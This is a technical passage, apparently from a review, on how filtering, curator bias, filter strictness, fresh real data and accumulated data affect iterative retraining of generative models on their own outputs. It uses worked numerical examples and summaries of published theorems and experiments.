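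Sumit and colleagues then ran five rounds with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 3,000 questions in each round and trained on its own answers. The answers became much less varied, and their entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about each next word, fell by 60 per cent between the first batch and the fifth. The researchers traced this to two ordinary settings. The model trained on each answer twice, and it sampled with a cut-off that drops the least likely words. When they trained on each answer once and removed the cut-off, entropy stayed level, at 0.292 in the first batch and 0.296 in the fifth, though they ran this version only once.

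Guo and colleagues trained on each passage three times, used the same cut-off and sampled at a temperature below 1, which further favours likely words. These settings may therefore have caused some of the loss of variety in their unfiltered chains. The developer's settings are also assumptions, in the sense that the loop reapplies them every round, but they are much easier to change than a network's learning biases.

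### When the model is its own curator

A model can also filter its own output. The curator's bias then comes from the model. The outcome depends on whether the curator stays fixed or changes along with the generator.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the most favourable result in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*. They prove that errors grow exponentially in repeated training without enough real data. They then let the model filter its outputs by its own confidence scores, with no outside check, and derive limits on the error for finite samples. With these limits, they show that self-verification alone can prevent collapse, even when all the training data are synthetic. Sumit and colleagues point out that the fixed base model scores the candidate answers to each prompt, so the later models don't judge themselves.

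In the running example, a fixed base model corresponds to a window that stays centred on the first estimate. Suppose that estimate came from 100 real observations, the noise stays at 1, w is 2 and each round has 100 accepted samples. The expected squared error then stays below about 0.03 indefinitely, whereas without a filter it reaches 1 after 100 rounds. The filter prevents collapse by keeping later estimates near the first one. It can't bring the estimate closer to the truth than the first model was, because the curator has no information about the truth beyond what was already in that model.

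If the window instead moves with the current estimate, it does not bias the mean. The curator rejects equally many samples on each side, so the average of the accepted samples equals the current estimate, apart from sampling error. The estimate still wanders, only a little more slowly, and after 100 rounds the expected squared error is about 0.78. If the developer also re-estimates the spread and the model accepts only samples within two of its own standard deviations, the spread shrinks by 12 per cent a round. After ten rounds it is 0.28, so the model is much more certain even though it has learned nothing.

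Sumit and colleagues saw a hint of this in Qwen3-1.7B. They kept the half of each round's answers in which the model was most confident. The model started out calibrated, but after five rounds its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.6 percentage points. When they kept a random half instead, the gap was close to zero. Accuracy was about 56 per cent in both cases. They describe the result as a warning, since they tried only one selection rule and ran it only once.

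Song and colleagues prove that if a model gives the same acceptance score to all the code it is likely to write for a task, the accepted code has the same distribution as the unfiltered code, and the next round of training is identical to training with no filter. They call this extreme case the "rubber-stamp regime". The theorem doesn't imply that a self-reviewing model must reach it. A model may be better at checking an answer than at writing one, for example if it can work through the problem a second time, and its scores would then still separate good answers from bad ones.

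Experiments by Song and colleagues partly support the theorem. They retrained four code models for five rounds, each time on 5,000 selected programs. In one version, the model rated 20,000 of its own programs as good or bad, and the researchers kept the top quarter. In the clearest case, these ratings rose while the model's performance on programming problems fell. With Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, 32 per cent of the programs that passed self-review in the fifth round ran successfully, compared with 33 per cent without any filter and 90 per cent with a filter that kept only code that compiled.

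But the external check did not consistently produce the better model. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

| Filter | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 37.2% | 58.2% |
| None, after five rounds | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| Code must compile | 9.8% | 12.7% |
| Self-review | 12.2% | 7.1% |

Self-review gave the best final result on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. Song and colleagues conclude that retraining needs verification from outside the model to be stable, but neither kind of filter made it stable in their experiments. A compiler is independent of the model and always applies the same standard, but it accepts any program with valid syntax, including one that solves the wrong problem.

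## Does a stricter filter change the destination or only the speed?

Some curators reject very little, such as a compiler that accepts any valid program, while others reject almost everything. According to Yi and colleagues, a curator's strictness affects the early rounds and the speed of convergence but not the end point. If they are right, relaxing a biased filter delays the error but does not prevent it.

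In the running example, the contraction factor depends on the half-width w:

ρ(w) = 1 − 2wφ(w) / (2Φ(w) − 1).

Near the curator's centre, each round multiplies the remaining distance by ρ, so halving the distance takes ln 2 / (−ln ρ) rounds. The last column of the table shows the estimate's typical long-run distance from the centre if each round has 100 accepted samples.

| Half-width w | Accepted at the centre | ρ | Rounds to halve the distance | Long-run scatter |
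|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.29 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.77 | 2.7 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.97 | 26 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.999 | about 650 | 0.8 |

With w = 3, the estimate still ends up at the centre, even though the curator rejects only one sample in 370 when the model is there. Nothing else in this loop moves the estimate in a consistent direction, so even a very weak filter eventually determines where it goes.

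Convergence can be slow, though. Suppose the first model is exactly right, with a mean of 1. With w = 0.5, one round takes the mean to 0.08. With w = 3, the mean takes 17 rounds to fall to 0.5, and with w = 4 it takes about 280. A developer who plans five rounds would end up with a mean near 0 under the strictest of these filters, but still near 1 under the loosest.

The scatter comes from sampling error. With n accepted samples in each round, its variance levels off at about ρ/(n(1 − ρ²)). For w = 3 and w = 4 this formula overstates the scatter because the pull strengthens further out, and the table allows for that. With w = 4, the estimate wanders across a range that includes both the curator's centre at 0 and the truth at 1, so a developer watching the loop could not tell where it was heading unless the batches grew.

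In a short loop, whether filtering helps can depend on how strict the filter is. In the earlier example with a bias of 0.2 and 100 real observations, one round at w = 2 reduced the expected squared error from 0.010 to 0.008. At w = 3 the error would hardly change, at w = 1 it would double to 0.021, and at w = 0.5 it would rise to 0.034. The stricter filters, w = 1 and w = 0.5, remove more of the first model's random error but replace it with most of the curator's bias.

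### The cost of rejected samples

Yi and colleagues count only the samples that the curator accepts. A developer also has to generate the rejected ones, and a strict filter can reject nearly everything when the model is far from the centre. With w = 0.5 and a model 3 units away, the curator accepts about 0.6 per cent of samples, so the developer has to generate about 167 on average to keep one. A batch of 100 would more likely than not contain no acceptable samples.

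The next table shows what it takes to bring the mean from 3 to within 0.1 of the centre, with 100 accepted samples in each round. The calculation follows the average path and ignores sampling error.

| Half-width w | Accepted at the start | Rounds | Samples generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 2 | 17,000 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 3 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 16% | 11 | 1,700 |
| 3 | 50% | about 80 | about 8,000 |

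The strictest filter needs the fewest rounds but the most samples, nearly all of them in the first round. The loosest discards few samples per round but needs many rounds. Of the four filters, w = 2 needs the fewest samples in total. If each round requires a large training run, a stricter filter may still use less compute overall because it needs fewer rounds.

A strict filter rejects fewer samples once the model is close to the centre. With w = 0.5, the developer then generates about 260 samples to keep 100, and the scatter is 0.03. Getting the same scatter with w = 2 would take about 2,400 accepted samples per round. A developer who trusts the curator could therefore start with a loose filter and tighten it as the pass rate rises. In this model, tightening the filter would not move the end point, because the centre stays the same.

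### When the noise can change too

In the running example the noise is fixed at 1, so only the width of the accepted range can vary. A language model developer can also adjust the noise by changing the sampling temperature. Sheen and Zhou analyse both settings together, in a regression with d coefficients and random inputs.

The developer fits the first model to n real observations, so its predictions are typically wrong by about e = √(d/n). The developer then draws m new inputs and generates an answer to each, adding noise of size σ̃. The curator, who is centred on the truth, accepts an answer if it lies within δ of the correct prediction. The ratio δ/σ̃ corresponds to w.

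After one round, the remaining error consists of error carried over from the first model and new sampling error from the finite synthetic batch. Sheen and Zhou found four regimes, depending on how δ, σ̃ and e compare. The table gives the squared errors, up to constant factors, when the developer refits all the coefficients and the curator accepts enough samples.

| Regime | Inherited error | New sampling error |
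|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold (δ above e) | (d/n) · min(1, (δ/σ̃)⁴) | dσ̃ · min(δ, σ̃)/m |
| Tight threshold, large noise (δ < e < σ̃) | (d/n)(δ/σ̃)⁴ | dδσ̃/m |
| Tight threshold, moderate noise (δ < σ̃ < e) | (d/n)(δ/σ̃)⁴ | dδe(1 + 1/(nσ̃²))/m |
| Tight threshold, small noise (σ̃ < δ < e) | d/n | dσ̃²e(1 + 1/(nδ²))/(mδ) |

The running example also gives a fourth power. For small w, ρ is about w²/3, so each round multiplies the squared distance by about w⁴/9. Halving the threshold at the same noise therefore reduces the inherited error by a factor of about 16.

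When the noise is small, the inherited error stays on the order of d/n however far the developer tightens the threshold, because the curator accepts mainly answers that the first model already gets nearly right.

With moderate noise, the inherited error still falls, but the accepted inputs vary less in the direction where the first model is wrong. The developer therefore has less information about that error, which is why the sampling error includes the extra factor 1 + 1/(nσ̃²). In simulations with 20 coefficients, 2,000 real observations and 3 million generated samples, an intermediate amount of noise gave the lowest error. With almost no noise, the model stayed about as wrong as before, and too much noise added sampling error.

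### Updating only some of the coefficients

Developers often adjust only part of a large model to save memory and computing time. In the regression, this means refitting s of the d coefficients and freezing the others at their first values. The errors in the frozen coefficients then affect every new answer.

With a tight threshold and large noise, the new sampling error is of order

sσ̃/m · [δ + (d − s)/(nδ)].

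Lowering δ reduces the first term in the brackets but increases the second, so the error is U-shaped, with a minimum near δ = √((d − s)/n). Below this point, a stricter threshold accepts fewer samples without making them more informative, because it does not remove the noise from the frozen errors. Sheen and Zhou froze 10 of the 20 coefficients in their simulations, which puts the minimum at roughly δ = 0.07.

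Their formulas also suggest what would happen over many rounds, which they analyse only for full refitting. Let F be the prediction error that the frozen coefficients cause and the others cannot make up for. If sampling error is negligible, each round brings the updated coefficients closer to the best values available given the frozen ones. A stricter filter only makes them converge faster, and the speedup is limited. Each round leaves at least a share F²/(σ̃² + F²) of the distance, so if F is as large as the noise level σ̃, even an extremely strict filter can at most halve the distance per round.

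Freezing coefficients would help if the curator is biased. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the updated coefficients would move to the curator's values, while the frozen ones would keep the values estimated from real data.

### An experiment with sentence pairs

Sheen and Zhou tested the effect of strictness on a real task, predicting how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5. For example, people rated the pair "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is playing a trumpet" about 1.7. A small pretrained language model turned each pair into 762 numbers, and a linear model predicted the score from those.

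The researchers fitted the first model to 2,048 pairs. They then drew 32,000 pairs, with repeats, from a newer collection and generated a score for each by adding noise to the model's prediction. They accepted a score if it lay within δ of the human score for that pair. Finally, they refitted either all the coefficients or half of them and measured the error on separate test pairs.

The experiment used 11 thresholds between about 0.04 and 3.8, with results averaged over 40 runs for each. An intermediate threshold gave the lowest error in both versions. The theory predicts this U-shaped error curve for partial updating, but for full refitting with plenty of accepted samples and large noise, it predicts that a tighter threshold should keep reducing error. Sheen and Zhou note that the human scores are themselves noisy, which could affect the results.

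In a second comparison, the researchers kept generating samples for each combination of threshold and noise until 3,048 were accepted, four for each of the 762 coefficients. The lowest error came from a tight threshold with an intermediate amount of noise. This suggests that strict filters did badly in the first comparison largely because they left too few samples to fit the coefficients.

The experiment covers only one round of retraining, so it can't show whether a stricter filter changes where repeated retraining converges. It's also somewhat artificial, because a developer who had a human score for every pair could train on those scores directly. Sheen and Zhou include a model trained that way for reference.

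### Bounds for many rounds

For repeated full refitting, Sheen and Zhou prove an upper and a lower bound on the error. Let D_T be the typical size of the prediction error after T rounds, and write w for δ/σ̃. The upper bound is

E[D_T²] ≤ (2w⁴/9)ᵀ D₀² + C·dδσ̃/m,

where C is a constant. It requires that:

- w is below some constant, which is at most 1 but has no stated value
- the first model's error D₀ is no larger than the noise σ̃
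- mw, which is roughly the number of accepted samples per round, is at least a constant times d² log m + (d + log m)(log m)²

The first term is the initial error, which shrinks by a constant factor in every round. The factor 2w⁴/9 is twice the approximate value of ρ² for small w, which allows some slack. The second term is the sampling error that remains however long the loop runs. It falls as δ falls, even though m counts all the samples generated, including the rejected ones. Under these conditions, a stricter filter therefore leaves less scatter despite rejecting more samples.

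The lower bound holds for any threshold and any starting error:

E[D_T²] ≥ (w²/(w² + C))²ᵀ D₀², with a different constant C.

It implies that reducing the error by a fixed proportion takes at least a constant multiple of w² rounds. For loose filters, this lower bound is far below the number needed. When errors are small and batches are large, Sheen and Zhou's formulas give the same contraction factor ρ(w) as the running example, so the number of rounds needed to halve the error grows roughly like e^(w²/2)/w. Between w = 2 and w = 4, w² rises fourfold, but the halving time rises from 2.7 rounds to about 650.

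Both bounds measure distance from the truth because the curator is centred there. With θ_c in place of the truth, they should also describe convergence to a wrong centre, although Sheen and Zhou do not draw this conclusion. Unlike their one-round results, these bounds allow the first model to differ from the centre by more than sampling error, but the upper bound requires it to start within σ̃ of the centre. In the running example, the bias and the noise are both 1, so a model that starts at the truth just meets this condition.

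### Keeping a fixed share

The thresholds so far have been absolute. Yi and colleagues prove their theorem for absolute thresholds but use relative ones in their experiments with neural networks. They keep the 10 per cent of images of each digit that the curator rates most realistic, and the top 12.5 per cent of news summaries.

With a relative threshold, the accepted range is wide while the model is far from the curator's target and narrows as the model approaches it. Suppose the curator in the running example keeps the 10 per cent of samples closest to 0, and the developer resets the noise each round. The mean starts at 3 and moves to 1.25 after one round and 0.03 after two. With 100 kept samples per round, this takes 2,000 generated samples, compared with 17,000 for the absolute filter with w = 0.5.

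This flexibility also means that selection never stops. When a model improves, more of its output passes an absolute threshold, but a relative one keeps rejecting the same share. Suppose the developer re-estimates the spread as well as the mean, and the model starts at the curator's centre with a standard deviation of 1. One filter accepts anything within 2 of the centre, and the other always keeps the closest 95.45 per cent. In the first round, the two filters reject the same samples. After ten rounds, the standard deviation is 0.66 with the absolute threshold and 0.28 with the relative one. After a hundred rounds, it is about 0.52 with the absolute threshold and about 0.000003 with the relative one.

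Variety shrinks even faster when the filter is strict and the next model copies the kept samples exactly. If the curator ranks outputs consistently and keeps the top 10 per cent each round, only the best millionth of the first model's output is left after six rounds.

When the curator prefers higher values, a relative threshold has an even stronger effect. The pass mark at 0 discussed earlier took a million rounds to bring the estimate to 5.4. If the curator keeps the highest 10 per cent and the developer resets the noise, the mean rises by 1.75 every round and passes 5.4 in the fourth. Keeping the highest 90 per cent raises the mean by only 0.2 a round, but in both cases it rises without limit.

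If the developer re-estimates the spread, however, the mean stops rising once the data no longer vary, and a stricter filter gives a higher final mean. Starting from 0, the mean ends at 1.2 if the curator keeps the highest 90 per cent, 2.0 for the highest 50 per cent, and 3.0 for the highest 10 per cent.

In the choice model of Ferbach and colleagues, the curator picks one of K samples. A larger K makes the filter stricter, but the limit is the same for every K of two or more. If 1 per cent of the first model's outputs are favourites and the curator always picks a favourite when one is available, the share of other outputs after t rounds is 0.99^(Kᵗ). One round with K = 4 therefore has the same effect as two rounds with K = 2. Favourites become the majority after seven rounds with K = 2 and after two with K = 16.

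When two curators take turns at random, K can also affect the destination, because a curator with little influence may lose all their favourites when K is small. Falahati and colleagues prove that the growth factors for the two groups of favourites differ from their large-K values by order √(log K/K). This is about 0.08 when K is 1,000 but 0.6 when K is 4, so their conclusions about the surviving mixture are much less secure for users choosing among four pictures.

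### When strictness moves the end point

A stricter filter changes only the speed of convergence if the curator's range has both an upper and a lower limit and stays centred on the same value, the developer restores the same noise in every round, and nothing else shifts the estimate. The setting of Yi and colleagues' theorem meets all these conditions, but many real loops do not.

Where the mean ends up depends heavily on the assumption about noise. The table shows this for the running example, with an absolute threshold and a first model that is exactly right. As before, one developer resets the noise, one re-estimates the spread and one copies the accepted samples.

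| Half-width w | Noise reset | Spread re-estimated | Samples copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | below 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.94 |

For the developers who re-estimate or copy, a looser filter permanently limits the damage, because the estimate stops changing while it still reflects some of the original data. A strict filter removes nearly all of the original data's information in the first round.

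Tightening a filter can also move its centre. If the curator narrows the accepted range from [−2, 2] to [−2, 1], the midpoint moves from 0 to −0.5, and so does the value that retraining converges to. Tightening a quality standard often has this effect, because a more demanding reviewer usually raises the minimum and leaves the maximum alone.

When a judge scores answers, raising the pass mark can change which answer repeated retraining favours. Suppose the judge's scores for the correct answer average 8, with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for a persuasive mistake average 7.5, with a standard deviation of 2. With a pass mark of 7, the correct answer passes 84 per cent of the time and the mistake 60 per cent, so retraining favours the correct answer. With a pass mark of 9.5, the correct answer passes 7 per cent of the time and the mistake 16 per cent, so the mistake eventually takes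 over. The mistake has the advantage at any pass mark above 8.5 because its scores vary more, so a developer who raised the pass mark beyond that point to keep out errors would make this one more common.

Strictness also affects the end point when something else pulls against the curator. In the earlier example, where learners assume that the mean is near 2 and each receive 16 accepted samples, the estimates settled at 0.95 with w = 2. With w = 1 they would settle at about 0.52, because the stricter filter pulls harder towards 0 while the learners' assumption stays the same. Fresh real data would pull against the curator in a similar way, so strictness would matter there too.

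## Can fresh real data hold the estimate near the truth?

Developers rarely train on synthetic data alone. If each round also includes new observations from the real source, the estimate settles between the curator's centre and the truth instead of at the centre itself. How close it gets to the truth depends on the amount of fresh data and the strictness of the curator.

### Where the two pulls balance

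Suppose that a share α of each round's training data is fresh and that the curator doesn't filter it. The rest consists of model samples that the curator accepted. The next estimate is the average of the two parts, so the loop settles where

m = αθ* + (1 − α)T(m).

In the running example the truth is 1, and the same equation becomes

α(1 − m) = (1 − α)(m − T(m)).

The left side is how far the fresh data raise the estimate in one round, and the right side is how far the curator lowers it. Near the curator's centre, T(m) is about ρm, which gives

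m ≈ α / (1 − (1 − α)ρ).

For other centres and truths, the estimate settles this fraction of the way from θ_c to θ*. The slope of the new map is 1 − α times the slope of T, so the loop is still a contraction with a single fixed point.

The table shows the exact fixed points for the running example. Like the other figures for this example, they come from the formula for T, exclude sampling error unless stated otherwise, and don't appear in a published paper.

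| Half-width w | No fresh data | 1% fresh | 10% fresh | 50% fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

With 10 per cent fresh data, the filter's strictness determines whether the estimate ends near the curator's belief or near the truth, whereas without fresh data it affects only how fast the estimate converges. A loose filter moves the estimate so little each round that a small amount of real data can offset it. (The approximation gives 0.81 for w = 3 instead of 0.73, because the curator's pull grows stronger further from the centre.) To keep the estimate within 0.1 of the truth, the developer would need 31 per cent fresh data at w = 3, 71 per cent at w = 2 and 87 per cent at w = 1.

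These results are less encouraging than those for loops without a curator, where any fixed share of fresh data is enough to reach the truth. A biased curator adds a new error in every round, which the fresh data must correct.

With 10 per cent fresh data and w = 2, a developer who re-estimates the spread ends up with a mean of about 0.58 instead of 0.31, and the standard deviation levels off at about 0.74 instead of falling to zero. A developer who copies the training data exactly ends up with a mean of 0.75 instead of 0.72. Fresh data also stop the mean from drifting endlessly under a one-sided filter. If the curator accepts everything above 0 and the developer resets the noise, 10 per cent fresh data hold the mean at about 1.77.

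Strictness has the same effect when the curator picks one output from several. In the earlier example with 60 per cent real data, type A, which made up half of the real outputs, settled at 58 per cent when the curator chose between two candidates. With a very large number of candidates, the formula Zhao and colleagues derive for this case gives 64 per cent. They also prove that with unlimited candidates, any positive share of real data is enough for convergence if the curator's favourites have positive probability in both the real data and the first model. The usual contraction argument fails here, so their proof measures distance differently. They leave open whether the process converges when the number of candidates is finite and the share of real data is low.

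### When to use the fresh data alone

In the running example, a developer who receives fresh data in every round would do better to train on that data alone. Ten fresh observations give an expected squared error of 0.1, while mixing them with 90 accepted samples at w = 2 leads to a squared error of more than 0.4, nearly all of it from the curator's bias.

Mixing makes more sense when the bias is small. With a bias of 0.2, the same mixture has a long-run expected squared error of about 0.033, a third of the error from ten fresh observations alone. But a developer who saved the fresh observations would have 30 after three rounds, and their average would be just as accurate. After that, the average of the saved observations would be more accurate than the mixture. Real developers also mix because synthetic data can cover tasks for which they have few real examples, which this example leaves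 out.

### Fresh data that pass through the same filter

So far the curator has filtered only the model's output. But Yi and colleagues' acceptance rule applies to any data point, real or synthetic, and a developer might well run the same quality filter on both.

If filtered real data make up 10 per cent of the training set, the fixed point at w = 2 falls from 0.32 to about 0.23. It falls to 0.22 if the 10 per cent is measured before filtering, because the curator rejects a larger share of real samples than of model samples. At w = 1 the fixed point falls from 0.14 to 0.04, and at w = 3 it falls only from 0.73 to 0.69. The filter removes the high observations, which are the best evidence that the curator's centre is too low. Even a model trained entirely on filtered real data would have a mean of 0.72 at w = 2.

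A filter that recognises where data came from has the opposite effect. Bakshi and Chakraborty consider a detector that tries to discard synthetic samples. If it wrongly discards a share e₁ of the real samples and wrongly keeps a share e₂ of the synthetic ones, the share of real data rises from α to

α(1 − e₁) / [α(1 − e₁) + (1 − α)e₂].

With α at 10 per cent, e₁ at 10 per cent and e₂ at 30 per cent, the real share becomes 25 per cent. In the running example with w = 2, this would move the fixed point from 0.32 to almost 0.6. The formula assumes that the detector's mistakes don't depend on a sample's content. If the real samples it discarded were mostly unusual ones, the detector would add its own bias to the curator's.

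### Keeping the old data

The standard remedy for model collapse is to add each batch of synthetic data to the training set instead of replacing the old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for this in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories and then on stories written by the previous model. The models got worse at predicting real stories when each batch replaced the last, but stayed level or improved when the batches accumulated. Image generators still deteriorated slowly with accumulation, and the faces they produced lost details such as glasses.

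Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression. If each batch replaces the last, the expected squared error after n rounds is n times its initial value. If batches accumulate, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds only 1/i² times the initial error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total error stays below about 1.64 times its initial value. Their model has no curator, and they left human filtering for future work.

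A biased curator changes the calculation. Suppose that the developer has t equal batches, the first of them real, and adds another batch of accepted samples. The estimate becomes

mₜ₊₁ = mₜ − (mₜ − T(mₜ))/(t + 1).

Near the centre, each round therefore removes a fraction (1 − ρ)/(t + 1) of the remaining distance. These fractions shrink, but 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so the estimate still converges to the curator's centre. Accumulation limits the damage from noise because the noise contributions add as squares, 1/i², which have a finite sum. The curator's errors all point in the same direction, so they add up without being squared.

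The estimate's distance from the centre shrinks like t^(−(1 − ρ)). At w = 2, the number of rounds has to grow about 21-fold to halve that distance. Starting from the truth, the estimate is 0.57 after ten rounds, 0.34 after a hundred, 0.20 after a thousand and 0.04 after a million. If the developer replaced the data each round instead of accumulating it, the estimate would be 0.06 after ten rounds. At w = 3, halving the distance takes about 200 billion times as many rounds, so accumulating data protects well against a loose filter for as long as any developer is likely to care about.

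That protection depends on the batches being the same size. If each new batch is as large as all the earlier data combined, the distance is multiplied by (1 + ρ)/2 each round. At w = 2, it halves about every six rounds, compared with just under three when each new batch replaces the old data.

When a fixed share of each new batch is fresh, accumulating data slows the estimate's convergence but doesn't change its end point, which is still the value in the earlier table. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, had already studied a growing dataset of this kind, with some new labels from people and some from the latest model. They proved that if each round of training adds a bias of at most δ, the total bias never exceeds δ/α, where α is the human share of the new labels. With 10 per cent human labels, the total bias is at most ten times the most that one round can add.

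Their example shows how δ can be large without a curator. Suppose two thirds of a set of ambiguous photographs show nurses and the rest show doctors. A model that always gives the more likely label will call everyone a nurse, and those labels enter the next training set. A model that samples labels in proportion to their probability would keep the two-to-one ratio.

### Reusing real data and adding new data

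Accumulation fails to stop the drift because the original data make up a shrinking share of the training set. A developer can instead reuse the same real data in every round and keep their share constant. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) gives an early proof that this can stabilise retraining.

Let λ be the number of synthetic samples per real sample. Bertrand and colleagues prove that if the first model is close enough to the best one in its family, retraining with unlimited data converges to that best model whenever

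λ(1 + Lε/c) < 1/2.

Here ε is the distance between the best model's distribution and the real one, c measures how sharply the fit worsens away from the best model, and L limits how much that sharpness varies across the data. The proof shows that one round multiplies a small distance from the best model by at most

λ(c + εL) / (c − λ(c + εL)),

which the condition keeps below 1. Even if the family contains the true distribution, so that ε is zero, λ must be below one half, and real data must make up more than two thirds of the total. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the unfiltered running example, each round multiplies the distance by 1 − α, so any share of real data is enough.

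In one of their image experiments, retraining also remained stable with more synthetic data. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, was stable on CIFAR-10 with equal amounts of real and synthetic data, but on a set of faces the same kind of model was stable only with λ below about one half.

The theorem requires the best model to be a fixed point of retraining. This holds without a curator, because retraining the best model on a mixture of real data and its own output gives the same model again. When a biased curator selects the data, the best model is no longer a fixed point. The loop may still be a contraction, but it would then converge to a different model.

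In the running example, reusing the original real data at a constant share limits the curator's influence about as well as adding fresh data, but it pulls the estimate toward the original sample's average instead of the truth. With 100 original observations, that average is typically off by 0.1, and further rounds of retraining can't correct the error without fresh observations.

For models trained on data from contaminated sources, Bakshi and Chakraborty prove that if the later data contain no new information about the truth, then for any estimate based on those data, there is one at least as good based on the original data alone. This limit still applies when data accumulate, because the old real data add no new information.

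For their simple model of next-word prediction, they also give an exact formula for the expected squared error in round t:

Rₜ = (n₀/nₜ)R₀ + (1 − 1/nₜ)(1 − αₜ)²Rₜ₋₁,

where nₜ is the sample size and αₜ the share of fresh data. The first term is new sampling error, and the second is what remains of the previous model's error. With large samples of constant size and 10 per cent fresh data, the error levels off at about 5.3 times its initial value. If the samples grow without limit, it falls to zero.

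The error still vanishes even if the fresh share falls towards zero, provided the shares add up to infinity and the sample sizes grow fast enough, for example with αₜ proportional to 1/t and nₜ to t². This would not hold with a biased curator. In the running example, the fixed point approaches the curator's centre as α approaches zero, and so does the estimate, however large the samples are.

Bakshi and Chakraborty also trained a small GPT-2 model on film plots. The model collapsed when all later data were synthetic. Its performance changed little when data accumulated or when the share of fresh plots fell over time, and it improved when that share was fixed. They describe the fixed share as 25 per cent, but the recipe they list would make it 75 per cent, so the experiment doesn't show how little fresh data would have been enough.

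### When the curator's tastes follow the model

The calculations so far treat the curator as fixed, but people may come to like what they often see. Wei and colleagues model users who choose among a generator's outputs while their tastes drift towards those outputs.

They describe each output x by a list of features f(x), such as how strongly an image resembles each of ten kinds of object. A second list, uₜ, describes the users' current taste, and the reward for x is the match between the two, uₜ·f(x), which lies between −1 and 1. Users pick x from K candidates with probability proportional to e^(τuₜ·f(x)), so a larger τ means that they choose more sharply. With H(x) as the growth factor from the choice model of Ferbach and colleagues, one round consists of two updates:

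pₜ₊₁(x) = α p_ref(x) + (1 − α) pₜ(x) H(x)

uₜ₊₁ = (1 − β)uₜ + β f̄(pₜ₊₁).

The first retrains the model on a mixture of the users' choices and reference data with distribution p_ref. The second moves the users' taste a fraction β of the way towards f̄, the average features of the retrained model's output.

Without reference data, any output can become the only one the model produces. If the model produces only cats and users like only cats, neither will change. Wei and colleagues prove that retraining converges to such a state from nearby starting points when no other output has the same features. They describe this as a lock-in of whatever has a sufficient initial advantage, but their theorem requires the output to already make up more than three quarters of what the model produces, or more than seven eighths if its features have nothing in common with those of some other output.

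With enough reference data, there is only one end state, and the loop reaches it from any starting point. For a fixed taste, the proof requires (1 − α)Lₚ < 1, where Lₚ = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) limits how strongly a change in the model affects the next model. When tastes can drift, the condition becomes

(1 − α)(Lₚ + 2L_u) < 1, with L_u = 2τe^(4τ).

L_u limits how strongly a change in taste affects the next model. The speed of the drift, β, doesn't appear in the condition.

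These limits are extremely conservative. Even when τ is zero, so that users choose at random, the condition requires more than five sixths of the data to be reference data. When τ is 5, as in the main experiments, less than one part in ten billion of the data can be synthetic. Wei and colleagues say that the constants describe the worst case and that developers can use more synthetic data in practice.

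In a small example, adding reference data reduces the number of possible end states from two to one. Suppose there are two kinds of output, A and B, with unrelated features, and the reference data are 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B. Let τ be 1 and K very large, and let the users' taste always match the latest model's average output. With 10 per cent reference data, A's share ends at 93 per cent if it starts above about 47 per cent, and at 11 per cent if it starts below. With 50 per cent reference data, it always ends at 67 per cent. The theorem would require 99.7 per cent reference data to guarantee a single end state.

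That end state still differs from the truth, even though nobody had a lasting preference for A. Users see more of A, come to like it more and choose it more often. When the end point is unique, the result doesn't depend on the starting point, but it can still exaggerate whatever is common in the reference data.

Drift can be a benefit when the curator has a belief rather than a preference. Suppose the curator's centre in the running example moves a fraction β of the way towards each new estimate. Without fresh data, the estimate and the centre meet somewhere in between. Starting from an estimate of 1, a centre of 0 and w = 2, they meet at about 0.03 if β is 1 per cent and at 0.58 if it is 50 per cent. With any share of fresh data, however, both converge to the truth. The loop can settle only where the centre equals the estimate, and there the filter does not change the mean, so the fresh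 data alone determine where it settles. With 10 per cent fresh data, the remaining error halves about every 210 rounds if β is 1 per cent and every 8 rounds if it is 50 per cent.

### The image and text experiments

Wei and colleagues tested their model with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10. In each round, the generator produced 10,000 images and simulated users chose 5,000. The researchers then trained the generator on 5,000 images, combining chosen images with real ones in varying proportions. When users initially preferred aeroplanes and there were no real data, aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent of the output to more than 95 per cent in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 50 per cent real data, aeroplanes levelled off at around half of the output, close to the 55 per cent that the update equation gives for a fixed preference. With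 90 per cent real data, the ten classes stayed nearly equal whatever users initially preferred.

This is good evidence that real data limit the effect of a strong preference, but weaker evidence about changing tastes. In the main runs β was 0.01, so after 20 rounds the users' tastes had moved at most 18 per cent of the way from where they started. With 90 per cent real data divided equally among ten classes, every class also makes up at least 9 per cent of the training set, whatever the users choose. The output would therefore have looked fairly even whether or not the loop had a single end state.

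A diffusion model followed the same pattern more slowly. Without real data, aeroplanes reached 58 to 59 per cent after ten rounds in three runs, while the images became blurrier. The text experiment used GPT-2 and news stories in four categories. When users preferred sport and there were no real data, sport made up more than 90 per cent of the output by the tenth round. Adding real news lowered sport's share, but the proportions fluctuated, and GPT-2 produced uneven categories even when it trained only on an even mixture of real stories. A model that can't reproduce its training mixture won't settle exactly where the equations predict, even if the real data are perfect.

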